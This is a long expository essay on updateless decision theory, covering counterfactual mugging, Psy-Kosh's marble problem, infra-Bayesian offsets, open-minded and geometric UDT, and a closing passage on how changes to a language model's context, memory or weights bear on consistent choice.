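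The guarantee fails if a small change in policy can make predictions jump, as it would if a predictor filled the box only for agents *certain* to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, the only optimal policy isn't ratifiable under any theory that meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and that its choice makes the same choice by that copy more likely. The second is that the agent gives no credence to situations that cannot arise.

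The guarantee also requires copies to randomize independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or do nothing. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and its simulation randomize independently, choosing a box at random gains $0.50 on average. If they always make the same random choice, any box the agent takes is empty, so its best policy is to do nothing. But if the agent expects its simulation to do nothing, each box has an even chance of containing the $3, so an agent following CDT pays the dollar. Software copies could easily be correlated in this way, since copies that start from the same random seed make the same "random" choices.

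It is also unclear whether these credences are really beliefs. Cooper and colleagues note that restricting an agent's credence to copies that share its observations can fail in a twin prisoner's dilemma where the twins wear differently coloured shoes. To cooperate for causal reasons, a player must give some credence to being her twin, even though she can see from her shoes that she isn't. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. But such a credence is then a weight that makes CDT's calculation match the ex ante one, and no longer describes what the player thinks is true. To find that weight, she must already know how others respond to her policy, and an updateless agent could use that knowledge directly.

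### Psy-Kosh's marble problem

A puzzle from a forum user called Psy-Kosh produces a similar conflict without predictors or simulations. Ten people who want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and each gets a marble. If a fair coin landed tails, nine of the marbles are green. If it landed heads, only one is. Everyone with a green marble says yes or no, and a donor gives the following amounts, or nothing if the answers differ:

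| Answer from everyone with a green marble | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| No | $700 | $700 | $700 |

These figures come from *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a forum post that calls the people with green marbles "deciders". Beforehand, the group should agree to say no. But anyone who gets a green marble should have a credence of 0.9 in tails, since nine people in ten get one after tails and one in ten after heads. If everyone with a green marble reasons alike, saying yes now appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, while saying no is worth $700.

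The credence of 0.9 is correct, so the conflict must come from how the person uses it. One reader of the post proposed dividing each donation among the people whose answers produced it. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and saying no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. Both figures are one fifth of the ex ante values, so saying no is still better, as in the original plan.

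The $910 figure shows the double counting that EDT risks with thirding. The agent treats its own answer as settling everyone's, and also gives tails nine times the weight of heads because nine people answer if the coin lands tails. A CDT agent with the same credence avoids this double counting but can still settle on the worse policy. If it expects the others to say no, saying no is worth $700 and saying yes only $10. If it expects them to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no only $70. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, although saying yes raises $150 less on average.

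Counterfactual mugging looks like a limiting case of this problem. Suppose N people share a bank account. After tails, all but one of them get a green marble, and agreeing to pay costs the account $100. After heads, only one gets a green marble, and agreeing brings in $10,000. Everyone with a green marble gives the same answer. Someone who updates on getting a green marble, and treats their answer as everyone's, calculates:

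| Number of people | Credence in tails | Value of paying after updating | Ex ante value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 10 | 0.9 | $910 | $4,950 |
| 101 | 0.990 | $0 | $4,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | −$89.90 | $4,950 |
| Limit | 1 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The last row has the same figures as counterfactual mugging after tails. So anyone who would stick to the group's plan in the marble problem when the group is large enough seems committed to paying Omega.

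The numbers converge, but the situations still differ. However large the group, somebody gets a green marble after heads, and that person's answer brings in the $10,000. In Nesov's problem nobody makes a decision after heads, so the $10,000 depends on Omega's prediction instead. If Omega predicts by running a simulation that hears "tails", the agent might be that simulation, which puts it in the first row of the table, where updating causes no conflict. If Omega predicts in some other way, the agent is certain of tails and has no other decision-maker to coordinate with.

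The equivalence also depends on everyone wanting the same thing. People who share an account, or a charity, can regard the $10,000 as a gain for all of them. A reader of *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* recast the mugging with two people who care nothing for each other. A coin flip determines which of them is asked for $100, and if that person agrees, the other gets $10,000. Refusing is then ordinary selfishness, not a mistake about probability. The marble problem supports paying Omega only if an agent that has seen tails still values money in the heads branch, which a refuser denies.

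Before the toss, a rational agent would have reason to change itself so that its copies cared about one another. But this is another form of binding, and it does not help an agent that has already seen tails. In a comment on *SUDT*, a forum post that applies updateless choice to copies, the post's author imagines existing only in a ruled-out branch while still being able to influence the real world, and writes, "I definitely don't completely stop caring." That preference seems reasonable, but an agent can lack it without making an error in updating.

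### Carrying ruled-out branches forward

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning for agents in a world too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop it, explained in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent cannot fully model a world that contains it, because the agent is too big to fit inside its own hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent may therefore use a set of probability distributions as a hypothesis and judge each policy by the lowest expected value that any member of the set gives it. Kosoy also said that the theory "basically solves all the paradoxes", including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

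Its treatment of these problems depends on an unusual updating rule. The agent stores each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, λ is a weight, and b is a fixed amount of value called the *offset*. If f gives the return from each history, the pair values it at λE[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ. After an observation L, the pair changes as follows:

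(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

- L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The term λμL therefore keeps the surviving histories at their original weights and drops the others.
- The function g gives the return from each history under the agent's plan, so (1 − L)g is the return from the dropped histories alone.
- λμ((1 − L)g) is the expected value of those returns, using the weights the histories had before the observation. The rule adds this amount to the offset b.

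Ordinary conditionalization also drops the histories that don't fit the observation, but it discards their value and scales up the probabilities of the remaining histories. The infra-Bayesian rule instead adds that value to the offset. If g is the return function the agent uses for its choices, each plan's total stays the same, and so does the ranking of plans.

In counterfactual mugging, suppose that the agent starts with $100, so that no return is negative. After seeing tails, it calculates:

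| Policy | Surviving branch (tails) | Offset (heads) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × $0 = $0 | 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | $100 |

Paying is $4,950 better, as it was before the toss. The full rule also rescales the totals after each update, and it must rescale both policies in the same way. Subtracting each policy's own offset would remove the $5,050, and the agent would refuse to pay.

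This agent learns from the coin flip, since all its remaining histories contain tails. But a refuser will object that the $5,050 comes entirely from a branch the agent knows did not happen. The rule lets the agent keep counting that money consistently without giving it an independent reason to do so.

The offset has a less controversial use when the agent considers several distributions. In an earlier example, an agent with no idea whether a claim Y was true would pay to stop an informant from revealing whether Y and "heads" had the same truth value. Suppose the agent has 0.40 in cash and plans, whatever the informant says, to exchange it for the contract that pays 1 on heads. It then hears "the same", so the coin landed heads if Y is true and tails if Y is false. Without an offset, the worst result of buying is now 0, so the agent drops its plan and keeps the 0.40. The second number in each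 sum in the next table is the offset, which is the value of buying if the informant had said "different".

| After hearing "the same" | If Y is true | If Y is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.50 + 0 | 0 + 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keep the cash | 0.20 + 0 | 0.20 + 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the offset, the agent carries out its plan and has no reason to avoid the informant. Its two distributions differ on which answer was the lucky one, and the offset ensures that the risks still cancel out.

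The rule preserves a plan but does not find the best one. If the agent had planned to keep its cash after either answer, the offset would be 0.20 whether or not Y is true. In the worst case, buying after "the same" would be worth 0.20 and keeping the cash would be worth 0.40. The agent would therefore stick to its plan, which is worth 0.10 less than always buying. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole policies at the start, as UDT 1.1 does.

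The agent also needs a way to describe a predictor. One method includes a separate environment for each policy Omega might have predicted, and gives the agent an infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the prediction. An environment in which the agent could prove Omega wrong is then never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each policy as though Omega had predicted it correctly. This works for counterfactual mugging because the coin always has an even chance of landing tails, which would give the agent an opportunity to contradict a false prediction.

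The method does not work for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor. An agent that would leave the $1,000 if it saw that the second box was full may face an environment in which the predictor predicted that it would take both boxes and left the second one empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it can't show that the prediction was false. The method works if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake, but perfect predictors require a more general version of the theory. Kosoy's statement is therefore too broad for the simplest version.

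### The Newcomb experiment

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents the first working implementation of these ideas as a learning agent. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α then predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the agent's average reward is

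11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns the same. The threshold matches the formula found earlier for counterfactual mugging, 1/2 + c/(2R), with a cost c of $1 and a prize R of $10. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. At an accuracy of 80%, for example, always taking one box earns $8 on average and always taking both earns $3.

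The experiment is a weak test of infra-Bayesian updating. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and never updates its distributions. Because it knows the environment exactly, its worst-case value equals its expected value. An ordinary updateless agent or an EDT agent would make the same choices. The result confirms that the program compares policies correctly, but gives no evidence about the offset.

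The infra-Bayesian agent did update in experiments with slot machines, where nobody was predicting it. In one of them, the better-paying machine could be a trap that occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds had the trap, a Bayesian agent that wrongly put the chance at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution left it with a median shortfall of 39.6 from the best possible reward, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. These experiments bear on whether to plan for the worst case, which is a separate question from whether to keep counting ruled-out branches.

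The program handles *stateless* problems, in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next, so it could represent counterfactual mugging only by leaving out the difficult step. A programmer could give it the average payoff for each probability of paying, and it would pay whenever Omega was accurate enough. But it would choose before learning how the coin had landed, when even an updating agent would commit to paying. Testing the offset would require an agent that sees tails, updates, and then decides whether to hand over the $100. The paper leaves decisions with several steps to future work.

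## Which prior? Learning and partly updateless agents

An agent that keeps to its ex ante policy also keeps any mistakes in the prior used to choose that policy. Some supporters of updatelessness would still let an agent use one prior forever, while others want it to learn at least some things in the ordinary way.

The betting arguments can't settle which prior an agent should have. Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out that arguments from dominated strategies show only that an agent should act as if it had some prior and some utility function.

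Updating makes a bad prior less harmful. Suppose an agent starts with 1% credence in an absurd hypothesis, then makes observations that are a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is false. An updating agent's credence falls to about one in 100,000, but an updateless agent still gives the hypothesis a weight of 1% whenever it compares policies. The difference matters only under policy dependence, but it can do great harm if, under the absurd hypothesis, the agent's rewards depend on what it would do in the real world.

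### One coin toss, many payments

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega's coin landed tails, and the agent paid $100. Every week after that, Omega returns and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for each week in which Omega had predicted that the agent would pay after tails.

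If later money is not discounted, a policy of paying n times is worth $4,950n before the toss. Every payment adds the same amount, so an updateless agent that pays once has no reason to stop. After ten years it has paid $52,000 because of a prize it has known since the first week that it will never get. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always paid would collect the prize about half the time and end up far richer than one that refused.

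Demski suspects that many readers would pay happily at first and feel foolish by the hundredth week. One reader answered that the problem is much like a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, finds its behaviour here acceptable. Someone who made the first payment for its ex ante value has the same reason to make the hundredth, although repetition makes the cost more vivid. Demski later accepted that the example persuades mainly people who already share his intuition.

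He also sketches how an agent might pay only some of the time. Suppose it has $500 and Omega will ask five times. The agent maximizes the product of its wealth if the coin lands heads and its wealth if it lands tails, rather than the average of the two.

| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
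| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

Paying every time gives the highest average, but paying twice gives the highest product. An ordinary updateless agent would also stop at two payments if its utility were the logarithm of its money, because maximizing a product also maximizes the sum of the logarithms. The example therefore gives a reason to limit the payments, but an agent can have that reason without changing its prior.

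### A digit of pi

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is even, and pays $10,000 if the digit is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of 0.5. Once it calculates that the digit is even, it knows that the world in which it wins the prize is impossible, and not merely different from its own.

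*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post from 2012, gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program that will face Omega later, with enough computing power to calculate it. The AI must decide now whether the program will pay. Paying is a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and the AI considers the two equally likely. It should therefore write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. An AI that acts as it would have programmed itself to act needs a fixed "logical prior", and must keep giving weight to the impossible world where the digit is odd, even when the true answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

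A commenter objected that the problem is not well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but a competent agent could never have verified that. One suggestion was for Omega to compare two proofs, one that an even digit implies payment and one that it implies refusal, and to trust the shorter. This works only if the digit is hard to calculate and the agent's behaviour is easy to deduce from its code. If the digit were easy to calculate, a short proof that it is odd would give short proofs of both implications, because a falsehood implies anything. The original poster then suggested that this might excuse an updateless agent from paying when the fact is simple, just as a CDT agent that already knew 1 = 1 would never have committed to pay on the chance that it was false.

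Commenters also disagreed about whether mathematical ignorance is special. One imagined a safe whose combination depends on a calculation. Someone who hasn't done the calculation knows neither the answer nor what is in the safe, and the two kinds of ignorance feel the same. Another argued that an agent that sees a coin land learns only which of its possible worlds it is in, whereas a calculation can change its view of what the possible worlds are. On this view, the agent has to reevaluate its whole policy after the calculation, and it probably shouldn't pay.

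The choice of prior also matters for negotiations. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai considers parties who could agree now on how much weight an AI should give to each of their goals. Those weights will probably look wrong once the parties know more of the relevant mathematics. They could instead let the AI set the weights later, but a party that did worse because of how the mathematics turned out might regret having waited.

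### Lizard worlds

Even an agent willing to pay Omega forever has to worry about what else is in its prior. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives some probability to being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they greatly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updating agent would, including in situations that arise only on Earth.

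Let ε be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the reward. Paying Omega on Earth adds (1 − ε) × $4,950 to the ex ante value of the agent's policy, and refusing adds εR. The agent therefore refuses if

R > $4,950 × (1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.5, a reward of $5,000 is enough. If ε is one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $5 billion, but they can offer any amount because they are imaginary. Nothing the agent sees on Earth affects the calculation, even if it becomes certain that there are no lizards. Other imaginary beings could reward other behaviour in the same way, and the agent would have to take all their offers into account.

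Decision theorists usually avoid this problem by stipulating that the agent's prior matches the story. Demski points out that a real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff prior. This prior gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Such a prior includes many strange worlds, and we can predict that an updateless agent will pay Omega only if we assume that none of them gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

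Wei Dai doubts that this is a special problem for UDT. An updating agent might assign a high prior to a God who never intervenes on Earth but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Dai expects a reasonable prior to solve both problems by giving such beings little weight, and thinks that what makes a prior reasonable is a question more for philosophy than for learning theory.

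Demski answers that an updateless agent has both Dai's problem and the lizard problem. An updating agent has three protections: evidence can lower its credence in a strange hypothesis, a preference for simplicity can keep that credence low from the start, and a designer can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. Evidence and correction don't protect an updateless agent from the lizard problem, because neither changes its prior. A preference for simplicity doesn't help much either, because a world where lizards reward a certain policy may not take a longer program to describe than other worlds.

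Evidence can't show whether Dai's God exists either, because an agent would observe the same things if there were no God as if there were one who never intervenes. But if evidence did refute a God's existence, an updating agent could dismiss that God, whereas an updateless agent would have to keep obeying it. So Demski's claim that updateless agents are worse off seems right.

It is less clear how often this would matter. One reader pointed out that for every world that rewards a policy there may be another that punishes it, and the two would cancel out, as No-mega could offset Omega. Demski admitted he had overstated the problem, but he still doubts that everything would cancel. He thinks an agent with a broad prior not designed for the problem would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own world.

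### Updating after a delay

One remedy is to choose a prior in which no world's payoffs depend indefinitely on what the agent does in another. The agent could then stay updateless and still learn. One objection is that nothing in reality rules out an Omega who keeps coming back, so the agent would believe otherwise only for convenience. Demski compares the restriction to the assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no fatal traps. Nobody thinks this is strictly true, but without it an agent could not safely explore.

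The alternative is to let the agent update late. Under what Demski calls *Eventual Learning*, the agent at time t chooses policies using the beliefs it would have had after updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. Suppose the delay is one year. If the coin lands tails, the agent pays Omega every week for a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss. It also ignores the lizards once it has had a year's evidence that it is on Earth.

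This makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss, it would prefer a policy of paying forever and would bind itself to one if it could. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. The principle sets no minimum delay, so an ordinary updating agent also satisfies it.

A committed defender of UDT would answer that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior, because that is its best description of reality. Demski replies that people often trust beliefs they don't yet have. Alice may think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, or expect her own beliefs to improve. In principle she could stay updateless and adopt the policy of acting on Bob's beliefs once she hears them. But to evaluate that policy she would have to consider everything Bob might believe, which may be impossible if he knows much more than she does.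 For an agent with limited computing power, replacing the prior may take less computation than planning for every possible replacement.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Limited agents also fail to think of some possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worried about AI systems that commit too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking things through. An AI system in a similar race might settle on a policy before thinking of a possibility that would have changed its mind.

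When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the outset if it had been aware of that possibility. It then follows the best policy under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. It does not conditionalize on its observations.

For example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first and knows how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal predictor dares only if it foresees that she will swerve, while a "crazy" predictor always dares. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

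| Alice's response if the predictor dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if p is above 0.1. At first Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so her policy is to dare. Then the predictor dares, and she realizes that it might be crazy. A *closed-minded* agent would keep to its policy and crash. An open-minded Alice asks what p should have been before the predictor moved. If p should have been 0.2, daring is worth −2, so she swerves. If it should have been 0.05, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares, even though she is certain to crash because a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. In both cases she revises her prior to include crazy predictors, but she doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence that she is facing one.

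A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. If it knows that her revised p will be above 0.1, it can deliberately dare, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Alice could protect herself by refusing any policy revision that would make her exploitable in this way, but with p at 0.2, this would lower the ex ante value of her policy from −1 to −2. Macé and colleagues prove that no agent can always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior, and they prefer following the best policy.

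In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the writer of an earlier post on commitment races objected that the race would start again. Agents could adopt strange threats to make others aware of them, expecting the others to revise their priors and give in. A co-author of the post replied that Alice would also have wanted to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors all along. This is correct, so being unaware at first causes her no extra loss in this example. But agents would still have an incentive to make threats, which was the commenter's concern.

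The proposal also needs a rule for setting the revised prior. One idea, *reverse Bayesianism*, is to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If an agent gave two possibilities 0.75 and 0.25 and then assigns 0.20 to a newly discovered third, the first two fall to 0.60 and 0.20. The rule doesn't determine what probability the new possibility should get. Some philosophers reject it because discovering a possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

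Open-mindedness helps an agent whose prior leaves something out, but in the lizard problem the prior includes too much. An agent with the Solomonoff prior already gives Lizard World some weight, so it can't later discover Lizard World as a new possibility. It could escape the problem only by deciding that it had set its prior badly. Macé and colleagues think agents should probably be able to revise commitments after discovering better principles for setting priors, but they leave the details to future work.

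### Geometric UDT

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, uses the name more broadly, for theories that allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski wants such a theory mainly because designers don't know exactly what prior or values to give an AI. They would like the AI to learn these, but an AI that never updates might not act on what it learns.

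*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) illustrates this with an AI whose designers have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, rainbows or puppies. Soon after the AI starts, it will be able to tell which is correct. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If humans value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. In each pair of figures below, the first applies if humans value rainbows and the second if they value puppies.

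| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Average | Each hypothesis counts both worlds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value | 100, 90 | 95 | 100, 90 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 100, 0 | 50 | 200, 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0, 90 | 45 | 0, 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 90 | 95 |

In the simple version, an updateless AI makes whatever humans turn out to value, just as an updating one would. Problems arise when values also count what happens in other possible worlds, which Demski calls "nosy neighbors". If humans value puppies in this way, they want the AI to make puppies even in the world where humans value rainbows. Always making rainbows then scores higher, 100 to 95, so an updateless AI would fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that humans value only puppies.

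Someone's values may depend on a world that doesn't exist. For example, they may care about patterns in a mathematical system whether or not anyone ever runs it on a computer, and mathematics contains descriptions of other possible worlds. A being in one world might also simulate the other and create or destroy puppies according to what it finds. Designers could give such values a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be like this.

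He proposes treating the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI falls back on the policy that an updating agent would follow. Otherwise it follows the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. A variant first raises each gain to the power of that hypothesis's probability, which makes the result depend less on how the designers divide up the prior.

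When the hypotheses count both universes, the fallback gives them 100 and 90. Let k be the total share of the two universes that the AI fills with rainbows, from 0 to 2. The rainbow hypothesis gets 100k and the puppy hypothesis gets 90(2 − k). The fallback corresponds to k = 1, so their gains over the fallback are 100(k − 1) and −90(k − 1). One of these is negative unless k = 1, so no trade can benefit both hypotheses, and the AI keeps the updating policy.

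A trade would be possible if each universe were better suited to making what humans value in the other. Suppose a universe in which humans value rainbows could hold 100 worth of rainbows or 180 worth of puppies, while one in which they value puppies could hold 200 worth of rainbows or 90 worth of puppies. Putting puppies in the first universe and rainbows in the second would double the value of the fallback under both hypotheses, but an ordinary updating agent would miss this trade.

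The bargaining policy still maximizes expected utility under some prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which expresses the designers' actual credences. In the rainbow example, the fair prior gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2, just enough to offset rainbows being easier to make. Under the honest prior, making what humans value lowers expected utility by 5, but the designers avoid the risk that the AI will ignore their actual values completely.

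A commenter on *Geometric UDT* saw no problem to solve, arguing that if people don't care which world their favourite things are in, the AI should make rainbows because they are easier to produce. Demski agreed that this would be right if humans wanted an equal mixture of both. But if the probabilities express uncertainty about one true set of values, he thinks an AI should prefer a policy that is known to be better by those values, whatever they are. The bargaining policy is guaranteed only to do no worse by the true values than an updating AI would. If humans value rainbows, always making rainbows would have given them 200 instead of 100. Preferring the bargaining policy therefore means accepting a lower average to avoid the worst case, and that preference needs a separate justification.

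Other commenters pointed out that the formula can score a policy above the fallback even if it does worse under both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. In the simple version of Demski's example, making what humans *don't* value loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, for a product of 9,000, while the fallback scores zero. Designers can prevent this by excluding any policy that does worse than the fallback under either hypothesis, as the standard Nash solution does.

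A more serious fault appears when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No policy can benefit both, so at least one factor is never positive, and the AI has no reason to choose an improvement that would help every other hypothesis without affecting those two. Demski acknowledges this fault and expects machine-learned priors to contain many such pairs. He suggests that it might be enough to benefit a large coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but he hasn't worked this out.

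What Geometric UDT recommends also depends on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying gains $10,000 under one and loses $100 under the other, so the agent refuses. If "Omega tossed a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected gain of $4,950, so the agent pays. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, always paying gains $9,900 after either result, so the agent pays however the prior is divided. Geometric UDT therefore distinguishes problems in which every possible self gains from those in which one pays for another, but only if the designers assign those selves to separate hypotheses.

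### No general test for safe updates

These proposals all try to separate the facts an agent should update on from those it shouldn't. Martín Soto argues that no general rule can do this. An updateless agent can learn a fact and still ignore it, but it has to decide in advance which of its actions will depend on the fact, and it can't know whether that decision is safe. If it waits to see the fact before deciding, others can predict and exploit its reaction, but if it decides beforehand, it relies entirely on its prior.

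Suppose an agent is deciding whether to let its actions depend on the millionth digit of pi. A quiz show might offer $1,000 for the digit, and Omega might base a mugging on it. If the agent knew it would face only these two situations, it could use the digit in the quiz and ignore it when Omega asked for money. Soto argues that a real agent doesn't know all the situations in which a fact will matter, so it can't write an exception for each.

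Agents with different priors will also differ in which information they update on, which can make their interactions worse. With the payoffs from the game of Chicken, an agent that expects its opponent to yield to a committed driver will commit to daring if it puts the chance of meeting someone who never yields below 10%. If two updateless agents both put that chance at 5%, they both commit and each loses 10. Agents that could still react to each other's moves might have avoided the crash.

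Demski replied that an agent can have some of both benefits, for example by paying Omega only a limited number of times or only on some occasions. Soto answered that the conflict remains in each decision. The two views are compatible and differ mainly about what to study next. Demski is willing to assume that nobody punishes an agent for working out which beliefs it endorses, if this leads to a theory that also does reasonably well when the assumption is false. Soto would rather study the particular priors and environments that real systems are likely to have, where some kinds of information may be safe to use.

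### Learning about logic but not physics

In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. Kosoy would have the agent choose policies by a fixed prior over the physical world, but learn mathematical facts and act on them.

This division exists because physical experiments can be irreversible. An agent that tries something to see what happens may destroy itself, so it must rely on its prior to decide which experiments are worth the risk. It can usually check a calculation without that risk. Under this proposal, an agent would eventually stop paying an Omega that kept using the same digit of pi, but would keep paying one that used a new digit each time.

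The next table compares how the proposals handle the main test cases, taking Kosoy's division literally. It omits Geometric UDT because that proposal's answers depend on how one divides the prior.

| Proposal | Same coin every week | Same digit of pi every week | Lizard worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prior for everything | Pays forever | Pays forever | Always influence the agent |
| Eventual Learning | Stops in the end | Stops in the end | Lose their influence |
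| Open-minded updatelessness | Pays unless a new possibility or principle changes its prior | The same | Keep their influence unless the agent rejects the way it set its prior |
| Fixed prior for physics, learning for logic | Pays forever | Stops in the end | Always influence the agent |

Kosoy's proposal avoids loyalty to impossible worlds, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem of the lizards, since they are a hypothesis about the physical world. The boundary between mathematical and physical facts may also be hard to draw. Someone who reads the answer to a sum from a calculator learns a mathematical fact through a physical observation, and opening the safe whose combination depends on a calculation reveals facts of both kinds. Kosoy believes that a formal version of the proposal implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it.

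### What would decide between them

Solving one open problem could make much of the dispute unnecessary. Demski asks whether some prior is broad enough to learn about almost any situation, yet leads an ordinary updateless agent to eventually act on what it has learned. If someone constructed such a prior and showed that the agent still paid Omega when each request depended on a new coin, nobody would need to modify UDT to make it learn. If someone proved that no such prior exists, UDT's supporters would have to choose between learning and full consistency with the original plan.

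An agent also benefits from a fixed prior if it often meets reliable predictors who reward it for what it would do elsewhere, but it loses if most such predictors exist only in its prior. The agent has no neutral way to estimate how common these predictors are. Its prior gives the lizards their full original weight, and if it relies on experience instead, it has already begun to update.

Designers are in a better position, because they can use what people already know when they choose an AI's prior. They could give the AI their own present beliefs, which reflect overwhelming evidence against lizards, and make it updateless only about what happens afterwards. This would remove many absurd worlds while keeping the benefits of consistency in future dealings. It would also make the AI refuse some deals about facts its designers already know.

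Nobody can write down their own prior, so designers would have to give the AI an estimate and let it improve the estimate by studying people. Someone who regards a prior as simply part of what an agent is has no reason to ask the AI to correct its prior. Demski instead holds that some choices of prior are better than others. On that view, an AI that refused to revise a mistaken estimate would be making the same error as one that refused to learn what humans value.

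## Agents whose context, memory or weights change between decisions

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and its *context*, the text it is currently working from. Evidence arrives in the context, and the weights act roughly as a prior. But operators can also delete part of the context, retrain the weights or run many copies at once. These changes are unlike receiving new evidence, and the betting theorems assume an agent that gains evidence and keeps everything it already had.

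Changes to an agent's context, memory and weights each call for a different standard. An AI agent usually handles other people's money, so those people usually bear the loss when it falls short. The model itself loses something only if it has goals that the outcome frustrates.

| Change | Suitable standard | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| New text enters the context | Present predictions equal the average of the expected later ones | The user who relies on the predictions |
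| The agent loses memory | Beliefs fit the evidence that remains, and plans allow for forgetting | The user whose task the agent is doing |
| Training changes the weights | The new version is better, and outsiders cannot profit by foreseeing the change | The developer, or whoever honours the old version's deals |
| Copies or successors act | Their shared policy has a high ex ante value | The operator responsible for all of them |

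### New text in the context

When a model reads a document, the text changes its predictions while its weights stay fixed. This is the closest of the four cases to Bayesian learning, and the appropriate standard is *predictive coherence*, which requires a model's present prediction to equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after its next update. Reason and colleagues define predictive coherence for any procedure that predicts and updates, whether or not it has an explicit prior.

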